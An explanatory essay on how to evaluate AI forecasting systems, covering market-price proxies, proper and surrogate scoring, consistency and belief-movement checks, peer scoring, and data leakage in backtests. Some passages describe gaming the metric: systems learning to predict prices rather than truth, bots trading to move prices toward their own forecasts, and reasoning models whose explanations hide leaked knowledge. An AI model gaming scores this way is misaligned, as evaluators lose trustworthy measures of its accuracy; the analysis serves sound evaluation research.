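The largest test of prices is Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues' analysis of about a million forecasts, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus over ten years, with horizons from hours to years. They were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate later, mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

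The errors were concentrated in the subjects that policymakers care about. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events connected with elections. A proxy score on conflict questions therefore favours systems that exaggerate the risk of conflict. Early resolutions favour the same systems, because the first questions to resolve are the ones where the event happened. A good score on early resolutions is therefore not independent confirmation of a good proxy score.

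Calibration is also not enough for proxy scoring. The economics blogger Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, wrote of the overall result, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that a perfectly calibrated market can still provide no information.

Decker's objection applies to proxy scores. Suppose half the events in some category have a 5% chance and half have a 35% chance, and the market prices them all at 20%. The market is calibrated, because 20% of the events happen. A forecaster who gives each event its true probability is 15 points from the price on every question and gets a proxy score of 0.0225, while one who copies the price gets a perfect score of zero. When both are scored against outcomes, the copier's expected Brier score is worse by the same 0.0225.

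Correcting prices for known errors is difficult because the errors depend on several things at once. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the horizon, the subject, the combination of the two, and the size of the trades together explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration. A single correction for "politics" would therefore be wrong at most horizons.

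Long horizons also distort market prices. Suppose an event four years away has a 1% chance of happening but its contract costs 10 cents. To profit from the error, a trader must buy the opposite side at 90 cents and wait four years for a dollar, a return of 2.7% a year. If government bonds pay more than that and the exchange pays no interest on the stake, traders have little reason to correct the price. A system that correctly forecasts 1% would then get a proxy score of 0.0081, and waiting another year would barely improve it.

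Market prices are most accurate on short, repeated questions with quick feedback. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used five years of Kalshi data for seven American cities. The market beat the best single public forecast, the National Blend of Models, in six of them. Across all seven, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than the Blend's by the end of the first hour of trading. Market prices are a good proxy for scoring forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, but an evaluator can also wait a day and score against the outcome.

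### Thin markets and interested traders

Many markets have few traders, so the price may be one person's guess or several days old. Suppose the best offer to buy a contract is 20 cents, the best offer to sell is 34 cents, and the last trade was at 32. An evaluator who uses the midpoint, 27%, will rank a forecast of 25% above one of 30%, while an evaluator who uses the last trade will rank them in the opposite order.

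Thin markets may also lack the traders who make prices accurate. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) describes research that traced the platform's accuracy to about 3% of its traders. If such traders were spread evenly, a market with 50 participants would have one or two of them. Karger and colleagues chose heavily traded questions for ForecastBench, which helps but tilts the benchmark towards subjects popular with bettors.

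If a company's bot trades on its own forecasts in a thin market, its trades push the price towards those forecasts and improve its proxy score. A developer could do this deliberately or without any intent to cheat, and it becomes more likely as AI systems do more of the trading.

Insider trading makes a market price a better substitute for the outcome, but insiders may not trade until the last hour. GZERO Media's *The case against political prediction markets* reports that more than 150 Polymarket accounts correctly bet on the date of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026. One of them started buying 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was 17%. Until then, a system that had predicted the strikes would have scored poorly against the price.

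Bettors can also try to influence how a question resolves, which would damage scores against outcomes as well. *Polymarket is Making Wars More Dangerous* reports that more than $14 million was at stake on Polymarket in March 2026 over a minor Iranian missile strike near the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the year's scandals, and argues from an earlier experiment that markets can forecast well without real money. Play-money markets would remove much of the motive for tampering, and ForecastBench already uses one, Manifold.

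### Correcting the proxy

Two lines of research try to make such scores reliable. In 2017 Jens Witkowski and colleagues introduced proper proxy scoring rules, which replace the outcome in a rule such as the Brier score with an estimate of it. If the estimate is unbiased, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. In data from a large geopolitical tournament, the proxy scores were competitive with ordinary ones when few questions had resolved.

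A score against a crowd forecast or market price rewards forecasters for matching the value they expect it to have, even if they think that value is wrong. Someone who believes that an event has a 20% chance but expects the price to be 30% on the scoring day gets the best expected score by forecasting 30%. Training an AI system on such scores would teach it to predict prices. If similar contracts priced at 30% have paid out 20% of the time, an evaluator can score against 20% instead, but this works only if the same bias holds for the open questions.

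Surrogate scoring rules, which Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen published in 2020, allow the substitute to be wrong at a known rate. Suppose an evaluator has a rough Yes/No signal for each open question, such as whether the price is above 50%. Let e₁ be the share of events that happen despite a No signal, among all events that happen, and e₀ the share of events that don't happen despite a Yes signal, among all those that don't. If S₁ is the forecast's Brier score when the event happens and S₀ its score when it doesn't, the surrogate score is

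(  (1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀  ) / (1 − e₀ − e₁) after a Yes signal, and

(  (1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁  ) / (1 − e₀ − e₁) after a No signal.

A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. With e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1, its surrogate score is −0.131 after a Yes signal and 0.726 after a No signal. If the event is going to happen, the signal is Yes 80% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04, the same as the true score. If it isn't, the average is 0.64, which also matches. The correction removes the bias but adds noise.

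Surrogate scoring works only if the signal's mistakes are unrelated to the forecast, and a system that copies the signal breaks that condition. Suppose the signal is whether the market price is above 50%, and a system answers 80% when it is and 20% otherwise. If its true average Brier score is 0.16 on events that happen and 0.10 on the rest, its average surrogate scores are −0.11 and −0.05, both better than the 0 that perfect forecasts would get. An evaluator also needs the signal's error rates, either from resolved questions, which may differ from the open ones, or from other forecasters' reports, as Liu and colleagues propose.

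### Measuring the edge over the price

An evaluator can instead treat the price as a competing forecast, as ForecastBench's market score does, and subtract the price's Brier score from the system's once the outcome is known. If the evaluator uses the price at the time of each forecast, rather than one due-date price for all systems, a system that copies the market price scores exactly zero.

A system can score worse than the market in this comparison even if its forecasts contain information that the price lacks. Suppose that whenever a system forecasts 80% and the market price is 70%, the event happens 73% of the time. The system's expected Brier score is then 0.004 worse than the market's. But a forecast of 73%, which moves 30% of the way from the price to the system's forecast, scores 0.0009 better than the market. In general, a system adds information if the best weight on its forecast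 in such a mixture is above zero, but its own forecast beats the price only if that weight is above one half.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater did worse than the market on questions from heavily traded prediction markets, but that combining the two did better than the market alone. Confirming a small weight takes many questions. In the 73% example, a test would need about 1,700 independent questions to have 80% power to show that the weight is above zero.

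Betting profits are another measure of edge, but a model can match the market's Brier score and still lose money. Prophet Arena, the live benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave 23 language models the same news and current Kalshi prices for 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. For each model, it bet one dollar in every market on the side the model considered better value. GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5's bets returned 94 cents per dollar bet, the most among the five main models, and the worst of the five returned 81 cents.

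A model with a good Brier score can still have poor returns, because the same error loses far more per dollar on a cheap contract than on an expensive one. Suppose a model's forecasts are 3 percentage points too high on two events. It gives 6% to an event with a 3% chance that is priced at 5 cents, and 51% to an event with a 48% chance that is priced at 50 cents. Each error adds 0.0009 to its expected Brier score. A dollar bet on the first event returns 60 cents on average, while a dollar bet on the second returns 96 cents. In Prophet Arena, betting on the market's own probabilities returned 90 cents per dollar, so GPT-5's return of 94 cents may reflect a little information beyond the market's, though not enough to cover the costs. But the difference is within the margin of error, and the models date from 2025.

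All these measures need outcomes. For open questions, an evaluator can check whether prices later move towards the system's forecasts. If the system says 80% when the price is 70%, and the price a month later averages 76% in such cases, the price has moved 60% of the way to the forecast, and the system would beat a copier on a proxy score at that date. A copier never disagrees with the price, so this test gives it no credit. Crosier made a similar comparison for weather forecasts and found that the National Blend moved four times further towards the market between its updates than the market moved towards it. With an AI system, the evaluator has to keep the forecasts private and make sure that the system's owners aren't trading on them, because otherwise the forecasts may have moved the price.

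## What can be checked where there is neither an outcome nor a price?

A question about 2035 has no outcome yet, and often no market price either. An evaluator can still ask the system related questions, track how its forecasts change, compare them with other forecasters' answers, and calculate the score it would expect if its probabilities were correct.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

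Suppose a system gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and, in a separate answer, gives the Republicans 60% as well. If one of them must win, the two forecasts can't both be right. A trader who could bet at these odds would sell a contract on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, pay out $1 on the winner and keep 20 cents whatever the result. Economists call these bets a Dutch book, and the guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

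If a system gives both candidates in a two-way race a 60% chance of winning, its forecasts have a combined Brier score of 0.52 whoever wins (0.16 + 0.36), which is worse than the 0.50 that two 50% forecasts would get. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every contradictory set of forecasts, some consistent set scores better in every possible outcome. An evaluator can therefore find errors before any question resolves by looking for contradictions.

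In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, against ten rules of this kind. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both. The questions had already resolved, but only after the models' training data ended, so the team could compare each model's violations with its Brier score. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

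| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question, different wording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These correlations come from a handful of models, and general ability explains part of them. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures. The conditional rule may have done best because it is hard to satisfy with vague answers. A system that answers 50% to everything satisfies the other two rules in the table but violates the conditional one, since 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

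Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 more recent models for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall within various ranges. They then computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against each model's probabilities. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.91. On the same data, the profit measure separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier score separated only 32.

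The same method works on distant questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the most consistent model about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents, more than three times the profit for the next day's return. Paleka and Sudhir's team has also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

### Why consistency isn't accuracy

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is consistent. A system can also pass a consistency check because of how the evaluator asks the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share into one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased them. In the results reported in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, most models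 on Prophet Arena did so well on two consistency scores that the scores barely distinguish the models.

Removing contradictions does not reliably improve the forecasts either. Paleka and Sudhir's team built a program that adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, and found no reliable gain in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why. A system puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 point at 40%, and by at least 5 points at 50%, which is impossible. Changing both to 45% is certain to improve their combined Brier score. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the change makes a correct forecast for the 1-point question wrong, and the system will score worse on a benchmark that includes only that question.

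Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to repair contradictions among a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to ForecastBench questions. A language model without special training removed every contradiction they measured but worsened the Brier score by 4%. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind each related forecast improved the score by 9.3% and cut contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without access to the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Most of the improvement came from the evidence behind the forecasts, and the contradictions only helped identify which forecasts to re-examine.

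Consistency checks also miss much of the error. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) tests systems on 1,000 small artificial problems whose exact probabilities are known. On one problem, the right answer was 69.4%, but a system called Jev gave 84% when asked a yes/no question and 97% when choosing between two options. From the 13-point gap alone, we could infer that the two answers were off by at least 6.5 points on average, but they were actually off by 21. Across the four systems tested, disagreement revealed between 11% and 52% of the error. Kev, the most accurate system on the main task, was also among the least consistent. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 151% on average.

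### How far forecasts should move

Someone who expects to forecast 60% tomorrow should forecast 60% today. A rational forecaster's revisions are therefore unpredictable in direction, and the expected value of the next forecast, p′, equals the current one, p. It follows that

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)].

For a rational forecaster, the expected squared movement in a probability p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero when the answer is known. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this equality to test forecasters without knowing what the right forecasts were.

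A forecast that goes 50%, 70%, 50%, 70%, 50% makes four changes of 0.2, so its movement (the sum of the squared changes) is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. Its uncertainty is 0.25 at both ends, so the changes brought no net reduction. One such path is only weak evidence of irrationality, because the news may really have swung back and forth. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single path justifies rejecting rationality at 95% confidence only if its movement exceeds 2.69, which would take 68 changes of this size.

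Over many questions, average movement and average uncertainty reduction should match. Too much movement suggests overreaction to news, and too little suggests underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using this averaged test only when total movement in the data is at least 3, which 19 paths like the one above would supply. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, movement was 20% too high. Movement in prices on the betting exchange Betfair was about right once the researchers had filtered out rapid fluctuations.

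A language model may give a slightly different answer each time it runs. If this adds an independent error of about 5 percentage points to every forecast, each update adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the expected movement (the sum of squared changes in the forecast). After 50 daily updates, the noise alone contributes 0.25, which equals the total movement expected of a rational forecaster on a question that starts at 50%. Averaging five runs, as Metaculus' bots do, cuts this contribution to a fifth. To tell whether a system overreacts to news, an evaluator first has to measure the noise by running the system several times on the same day.

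The other problem is that some questions resolve early. Suppose an evaluator tests only questions that are still open, and an accurate forecaster gave each event a 20% chance of happening within a year. If an event hasn't happened after six months, its forecast should have fallen gradually to about 10.6%. In monthly steps, that is a movement of only 0.0015, against a fall in uncertainty of 0.066. The forecaster appears to update far too little because the evaluator has left out the events that happened, for which the forecast jumped to 100%. The test needs every question from the original set, including those that have resolved.

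Most direct evidence on language models concerns how their beliefs change as they reason, rather than as news arrives. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its next revision. When models reasoned step by step, it did in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, and in nearly all of those the models tended to move further toward what they already believed. On forecasting questions, a starting belief 10 points higher predicted about 0.4 points of extra upward revision per step. Setups with more predictable revisions had worse Brier scores. But another model, GPT-4o, assigned the numerical beliefs after reading the reasoning, and the models tested were released in 2025 or earlier.

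*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent articles sometimes worsened their forecasts, partly because the models anchored on rumours or gave too much weight to the latest events. The movement test can miss such a fault if an opposite one offsets it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A system that did both could show the right total movement while handling almost every piece of news badly.

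### Scoring forecasters against one another

Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind ForecastBench, and his colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. Organisers divide forecasters into groups that can't communicate, and reward each forecaster for predicting what another group will forecast. Since the other group is trying to do the same, the most obvious way for everyone to reach the same forecast is to follow the evidence. In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters under this scheme were about as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both were more accurate than forecasters who weren't rewarded for accuracy.

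Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a related measure, how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may mean that people who understand others' arguments worry less. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical view will predict the group well, even if that view is wrong.

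*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that applies peer scoring to a sequence of forecasters. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. When it closes, the organiser pays everyone except the last few according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the outcome. The last few get a flat fee.

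Suppose the forecast stands at 50%, a participant moves it to 60%, and the market closes at 70%. On a logarithmic scale the participant earns

0.7 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.061.

Moving the forecast to 40% instead would have lost 0.101. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that participants have the same prior beliefs and that their private information is independent given the true outcome. Under these assumptions, the final forecaster knows more than anyone before, so the final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth.

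Srinivasan and colleagues describe earlier tests of such mechanisms as few and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market's predictions were right 75% of the time, but its traders had expected their pay to depend on real outcomes, so this is weak evidence about traders who know from the start that it won't.

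Independence is the weakest assumption for AI systems. Suppose a group of models learned from the same commentary and all forecast 10 points too high on some type of question, with individual errors of about 3 points as well. Any two models would typically differ from each other by about 4 points, although each would be off by about 10. A forecaster with no error would be about 10 points away from everyone else and would rank last on agreement. A market price can contain the same shared error, but traders who notice it can profit by correcting it. In a self-resolving market, those traders would lose money unless later participants agreed with them.

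Models can come to share errors in several ways. Paleka and colleagues' paper on evaluation pitfalls notes that models may copy human forecasts of the same question from their training data or from search results. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of models' errors and the size of the market's, so models' errors only partly overlap with those of human traders. Models that share training text and search engines have more reasons to make the same errors. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer, on the principle that honest answers carry information about the truth, but a popular misconception would also help with that prediction.

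### The score that a forecaster's own probabilities imply

If a system's probabilities are right, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is p(1 − p). Averaging this over the system's open questions gives the score it should eventually get. For forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, the implied score is (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.09)/4 = 0.16. An evaluator can publish this number on the day of the forecasts and compare it with the actual score later.

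The comparison reveals overconfidence without a rival forecaster or any estimate of how hard the questions were. If events with a forecast of p really happen with frequency q, the actual score exceeds the implied one on average by

(q − p)(1 − 2p).

Suppose a system gives 95% to events that happen 85% of the time. Its forecasts imply an average Brier score of 0.0475, but its actual score will average 0.1375. About 50 independent resolved questions would be enough to detect this gap with 80% power, far fewer than it takes to separate two good forecasters. As with any score, the evaluator should count only questions whose deadlines have passed, because including those that resolve Yes early would make an accurate forecaster look badly wrong.

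Comparing a system's implied Brier score with its actual one is the movement test with a single step, from the forecast to the outcome. The squared movement in that step is the Brier score, and the uncertainty it removes is p(1 − p). Neither check can detect errors in forecasts of 50%, where 1 − 2p is zero. A system that answers 50% to every question has an implied score of 0.25 and will score exactly 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so an evaluator should make the comparison separately for low, middling and high forecasts. The gap between the implied and actual scores is not a proper score, and ranking systems by it would favor those that stay near 50%.

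### A forecaster that passes every check

If a system's forecasts guarantee a trader a profit of 20 cents on the dollar, or swing by 20 percentage points a week without settling, they are faulty however the questions resolve. An evaluator can reject the system within weeks, even if all its questions concern 2035.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them, because a program that only reports how often each type of event happened in the past could pass them. Its probabilities fit together because they all come from one set of records. It makes no needless revisions, and it agrees with every other program that uses the same records. If the past is a fair guide, its actual score will match the score its probabilities imply.

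In the earlier example, a calibrated market priced events at 20%, although half had a 5% chance and half a 35% chance. The program also gives them all 20%, so its implied score is 0.16. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart has an implied score of 0.1375, and so does one who sorts the events into 5% and 35% at random. The random sorter's actual score will average 0.1825, worse than the program's, but that difference appears only when the questions resolve.

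## How far can a test on past questions be trusted?

Only outcomes can distinguish a skilled forecaster from one that sorts questions at random, and past questions already have outcomes. In a retrodiction test, a system answers past questions as if they were still open, so an evaluator can score the answers immediately and a developer can compare two prompts on a thousand questions in an afternoon.

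Investors have long tested trading rules on past data. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* gives the example of a rule that buys companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings. Anyone with old prices and accounts can calculate what this rule would have earned, because it uses only those numbers. Human traders aren't tested this way, because they can't forget Brexit and report what they would have done before the vote. A language model can't forget either, but its training data stop at some date, so an evaluator can ask it about later events. Even then, outcomes can leak into the test through the model's memory, its search results, the choice of questions or their wording.

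### What the model remembers

A model with training data from 2025 may have read how a question about 2024 turned out. A vague memory is enough to distort its score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that moves a forecast part of the way, a fraction w, from what the model would honestly have said towards the actual outcome. The error shrinks to (1 − w) of its honest size, and because the Brier score squares the error,

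score with leak = (1 − w)² × honest score.

Suppose an event happened, and the model would have given it a 40% chance without any memory of the outcome, for a Brier score of 0.36. If memory moves the forecast 30% of the way to the outcome, the forecast becomes 58% and the score falls to 0.18, about half of what it would have been. If memory moves it halfway, the forecast becomes 70% and the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would give. The score improves most on outcomes the model would otherwise have considered unlikely.

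To measure the effect of leaks, Zhang and Stadie gave two copies of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, extra training on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The training text was the same except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One leaked document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The gain from a single document equals about seven months of progress at the rate ForecastBench's best models were improving in 2025. With 64 documents, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The experiment covers one model and a short period of extra training, so the exact sizes may not carry over to other models.

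To avoid testing a model on answers it saw in training, evaluators usually ask only about events after its knowledge cutoff. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it said it knew of no meeting. When the prompt told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that the training data ran past the stated cutoff, because the press had already discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

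Later information can also reach a model in other ways. Some developers state a cutoff only for the main body of training text, then adjust the model with newer feedback from users. The hidden instructions that companies add to their products can also contain news. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using the release date as the safe limit, since a model can't contain text from after its release unless its maker updates it.

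### Telling a model to forget

Using the release date leaves few questions, so some evaluators use older ones and tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would score about equally well on both sets.

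The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the older and newer questions. The remaining gap was 0.086 for models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the others. Differences in difficulty explain little of this gap, because human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

The instruction to forget worked least well on politics and geopolitics, the subjects of most interest to governments. It closed only 33% of the gap there, compared with 91% on business questions, probably because the press covers elections and wars so heavily that their outcomes appear many times in the training data.

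Reading a model's explanations doesn't reveal the leaks either. When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to anything after the pretended date, compared with 98.2% for the other models. Yet the reasoning models leaked more, with a remaining gap of 0.097 against 0.067.

Training can reduce leakage more than a prompt can. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two Qwen models to list dated evidence for each prediction, and rewarded accuracy only when none of that evidence was later than the pretended date. The measured leakage rate fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% across three tasks: ranking shares, estimating athletes' salaries and predicting court rulings. But this rate depends on the evidence the model lists, and a model can list only evidence from before the pretended date while its memory of the outcome still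 affects its forecast.

Developers can also train a model only on text written before a chosen date. Such a model can't have memorized later events, but it is a poor substitute for the model people will use, which has more recent training data.

### Testing for memory

The obvious check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison where no leak was possible, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoffs of five leading models. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier half of those questions, by up to 0.061. A model's background knowledge is freshest just after its cutoff and then becomes outdated, which produces the same pattern as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the two effects, however many questions the evaluator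 adds. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out a leak either, because the older questions may have been harder and a leak may have offset the difference.

In Li and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better) on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek's training data extended past those months, while GPT-5.1's didn't. On questions new to both models, they scored about the same (0.23 and 0.21). Most of the 0.068 difference on the 2024 questions is probably due to leakage, but some of it may come from DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge.

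Zhang and Stadie propose testing for leaks by looking for a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff, because background knowledge goes stale gradually while memory of outcomes stops at once. The jump was 0.052 in their copy of Qwen with planted leaks and 0.012 in the clean copy. They also compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. Among leading models, they found one clear jump, of 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based on only 60 questions from before that date. They found no significant leak in the others, but their tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 or more, and smaller leaks would be enough to change a close ranking.

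Another kind of test is to ask a model for something that nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 2 transcripts of companies' investor calls from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each company faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also gave a model the biographies of candidates in US House elections decided by between 0.5% and 2% of the vote. It picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, although such close races should be nearly coin flips.

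Failing a test of this kind is strong evidence of a leak, but passing shows little, since a model may remember the pandemic and mention only "remote work". Sarkar and Vafa also found that telling the model not to use future information didn't stop the leaks. Removing names wasn't reliable either, because a model could identify the company from the rest of the transcript 70% of the time.

### When memory matters and when it doesn't

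Leaks can change which models look best. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 208 questions from the play-money market Manifold. The average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten large commercial ones. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, it was only 8.9% worse. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. The second ranking isn't reliable either, because both groups' average forecasts on those 94 questions scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

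Another large test showed little sign that models were recalling outcomes. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without access to search. The four Claude models scored slightly better on questions that resolved after June 2025 than on those that resolved before 2025. Three of the four had stated cutoffs later than June 2025, so they may have seen some of the later outcomes. But Claude Opus 4.1, which had a cutoff of March 2025, showed the same pattern, scoring 0.211 on the older questions and 0.183 on the newer ones (lower is better).

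The kind of question probably explains the difference. Many of the Polymarket questions concerned sports results, the weather and cryptocurrency prices, which leave little trace in training text. For every Claude model, heavily traded questions were harder than obscure ones in the newer set but not in the older set, as one would expect if the models remembered only prominent events. A test on past questions is therefore least trustworthy for famous events, such as elections and wars.

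### Search engines that don't respect the date

Forecasters usually do poorly without news, so most retrodiction tests let the system search the web with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well Google's filter works. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched for pages from before the question's opening date, collecting 38,879 pages in total. A language model then graded each page for information from after that date, and its grades agreed well with those of two human readers on a sample.

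For 71% of questions, at least one page found through Google contained enough information for a strong inference about the answer, and for 41% at least one page contained the answer itself. In the version published in July 2026, El Lahib and colleagues report higher rates for DuckDuckGo, another search engine, at 81% and 55%. Only about 1.2% of the Google pages contained an answer, but the team collected about 100 pages per question, so many questions were affected.

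Later information got past the filter in four ways:

- The owner of a page updated it. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, listed North Korean launches up to 2023.
- A box of related stories changed. An article from 2016 carried a link to news of a North Korean launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- The page gave a wrong date. One that described itself as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
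- Something was missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which told the reader that no war had started by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how much leaked answers help a forecaster, using 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which some page had revealed the answer. With only clean pages, the open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no search at all (0.244). With only the pages that contained major leaks, it scored 0.108. These figures come from the worst-affected questions, so they overstate the effect on a whole test. If scores improved by 0.134 on 41% of questions and did not change on the rest, the average would improve by about 0.055. Even that may be too high, because a real system has to find the few leaked pages among many clean ones.

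The distortion is also greater for older questions. More than 46% of the pages retrieved for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained some later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

Financial data also change after the fact. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a system tested on questions from 2000 may receive earnings figures that no investor had at the time.

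### Old pages in a new order

Even when search results include only pages written before a cutoff date, today's search engine ranks them using what it has learned since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The search engine had learned these associations from the pandemic and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A forecaster who sees such results gets a hint about what will matter, even though none of the pages contains later information.

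Filters that remove pages containing later information can't fix this, because the pages involved contain none. A filter can also introduce an error. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the article, so the system never receives evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

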